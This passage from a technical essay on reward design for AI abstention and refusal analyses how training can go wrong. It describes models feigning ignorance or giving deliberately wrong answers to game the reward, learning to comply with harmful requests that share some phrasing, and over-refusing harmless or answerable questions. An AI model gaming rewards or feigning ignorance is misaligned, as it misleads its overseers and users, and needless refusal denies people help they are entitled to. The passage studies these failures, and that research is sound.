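| When did *Casino Royale* come out? | 1 / 0 | Asks which film: 1 / 0.9 | Gives the 2006 date: 0 / 0.7 |
| Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? | 1 / 0.3 | Knows of no such novel: 1 / 1 | Invents an author: 0 / 0 |
| Draw me a cat (to a text-only model) | 1 / 0.3 | Explains that it only produces text: 1 / 1 | Claims to have attached a drawing: 0 / 0 |
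| How do I pick a front-door lock? | 1 / 0.1 | Declines and suggests a locksmith: 1 / 0.6 | Writes the tutorial: 0 / 0 |

The fitting response always scores highest under the typed reward, but under the pooled reward it always ties with the stock refusal, which has the advantage that the same sentence works for all four requests. The stock refusal also scores higher than the 2006 date under the pooled reward, even though the date would satisfy 70% of users.

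The values of 0.3 and 1 come from the closest published experiment, in which Liang, Zhai and Kang (*Abstain-R1*, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, plus 0.7 if a second model confirmed that the response named what was missing. It lost a point for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question. With that penalty, the trained model declined 20.4% of answerable questions, close to the 18.8% it had declined before training. Without the penalty, it declined 36.2%.

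They also trained a version without the reward for naming the right reason, which makes the reward pooled across the different causes of uncertainty.

| Reward on unanswerable questions | Unanswerable declined (%) | Answerable declined (%) | Right reason, among correct abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any abstention | 64.5 | 17.2 | 78 |
| Higher for the right reason | 68.1 | 20.4 | 81 |

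Rewarding the right reason made little difference. The model declined slightly more of both kinds of question but told them apart no better, with a d′ of 1.3 with or without the reward. It learned to give the right reason mostly from supervised fine-tuning. A version that skipped that stage still abstained on 65% of unanswerable questions but gave the right reason in only 13% of those abstentions, so it usually earned the 0.3 points for abstaining but not the 0.7 for the reason. These are small differences between single training runs, and Liang and colleagues did not include safety refusals, where the reasons differ more.

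### When the judgement of the kind is wrong

A typed reward depends on a judge, usually another model, correctly identifying which kind of response a request calls for. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training requests are harmful, and the judge misclassifies 10% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. It then labels 450 harmful requests and 950 harmless ones as harmful, so about two thirds of the requests labelled harmful are harmless. If the reward favours refusing every request with that label, it trains the model to refuse those 950 harmless requests.

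Safe completion avoids much of this problem because its reward is based on the response and doesn't require sorting requests into two groups first. A full answer to a harmless question is safe even if the question sounds alarming. A judge can still misjudge a response.

On the 50 harmful requests that the judge mistakes for factual questions, an accurate lock-picking tutorial would earn a full point as a right answer. Whether the model can predict these errors matters more than their average rate. If they are random, the tutorial earns 0.1 points on average, while declining and suggesting a locksmith earns at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the model still learns to decline. But the errors might all fall on requests with something in common, such as being phrased as questions for a novel. Within that group the tutorial always earns more, and the model can learn to comply whenever it recognises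 the phrasing.

An error rate of 10% may also be optimistic. The small classifier that von Recum and colleagues trained did far worse, though it chose between many more categories.

### Naming the reason that pays best

If the judge relies on the model's stated reason, the model has an incentive to state whichever reason earns the most. In the table, an honest objection to the lock-picking request earns 0.6, while a correctly identified gap in knowledge earns 1. The model could instead claim not to know how such locks work. Suppose the judge accepts this excuse with probability x and otherwise gives 0.1 for a safe but unhelpful reply. The excuse then earns 0.1 + 0.9x on average, which is more than the honest objection earns when x is above about 56%.

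If declining out of uncertainty and declining out of objection each earned at most 0.6, a false excuse could never earn more than the true reason. A developer can also have the judge decide which reason applies from the request, before it sees the response, and test claims of ignorance by sampling the model's answers to the same question.

No experiment here tests whether models switch reasons in this way, but models do learn to feign ignorance when the reward favours it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, doubled the weight of the Brier score in the reward that Damani and colleagues used. With that change, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 points, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

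They trained Qwen2.5-3B with this reward on questions with some of the sources missing. Its accuracy on the easiest questions was 53%, compared with 63% under a reward for accuracy alone. On the hardest, where giving up is most advantageous, it was 10% compared with 21%. In some of these cases, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the original weight, accuracy hardly changed. But the flawed reward left accuracy unchanged on one of the two maths datasets.

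A proper scoring rule is not enough by itself. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) proves that its logarithmic score is highest when a model states its true chance of being right. But such a score gives no credit for being right, so a model can score very well by giving wrong answers and reporting low confidence in them. When Tan and colleagues trained models on a logarithmic score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero.

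### The weights that remain shared

Separate rewards still change the same weights, even with correct labels and no gaming. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how much this can matter. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of questions it could answer well and questions it mostly got wrong. A right answer earned 1, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost points, so the best policy was to answer the first group and decline the second.

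Within ten training steps, the model's typical probability of answering the questions it knew fell from 100% to less than 1%. When the researchers made it respond, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the difficult questions only, and the model kept answering the questions it knew. The reward for declining difficult questions had therefore made the model stop answering the ones it knew, even though no question had the wrong reward.

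The model could not easily recover because the size of each correction is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.008 when p is 0.8%. The standard penalty for drifting from the original model shrinks by the same factor. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

The method of comparing responses can distort the reward further. Suppose seven of eight responses to a question abstain and one gives a wrong answer. A common version rescales the scores within each group of responses, so the wrong answer has the same effect whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. Che and colleagues calculate that this rescaling would lower the confidence threshold for answering to 50% under a reward designed to set it at 82%.

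Collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average. That may be why Wei and colleagues did not see it on CRAG with retrieved documents, where their model started with more right answers than wrong ones. Che and colleagues had the model choose between answering and declining with its first word, and did not test refusals in free text.

To fix this, they have the model answer every question in training, reward it for both accuracy and honest confidence, and apply the threshold only when it is in use. With this method, the smaller model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But they read the confidence from the model's activations and did not test whether the model could state it in words.

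Knowledge abstention and safety refusal may be less closely linked than two groups of factual questions, but Son and colleagues found that they share a component, so even a typed safety reward could affect abstention. Typed rewards add a penalty when the effect spreads. Liang and colleagues, for example, deducted a point when the model declined an answerable question. The penalty works only if the training data include answerable questions as well as harmful requests. Safe completion and confidence rewards also give the model less credit for declining, but their developers tested them separately, on different models, so it is unknown how they would interact in one model.
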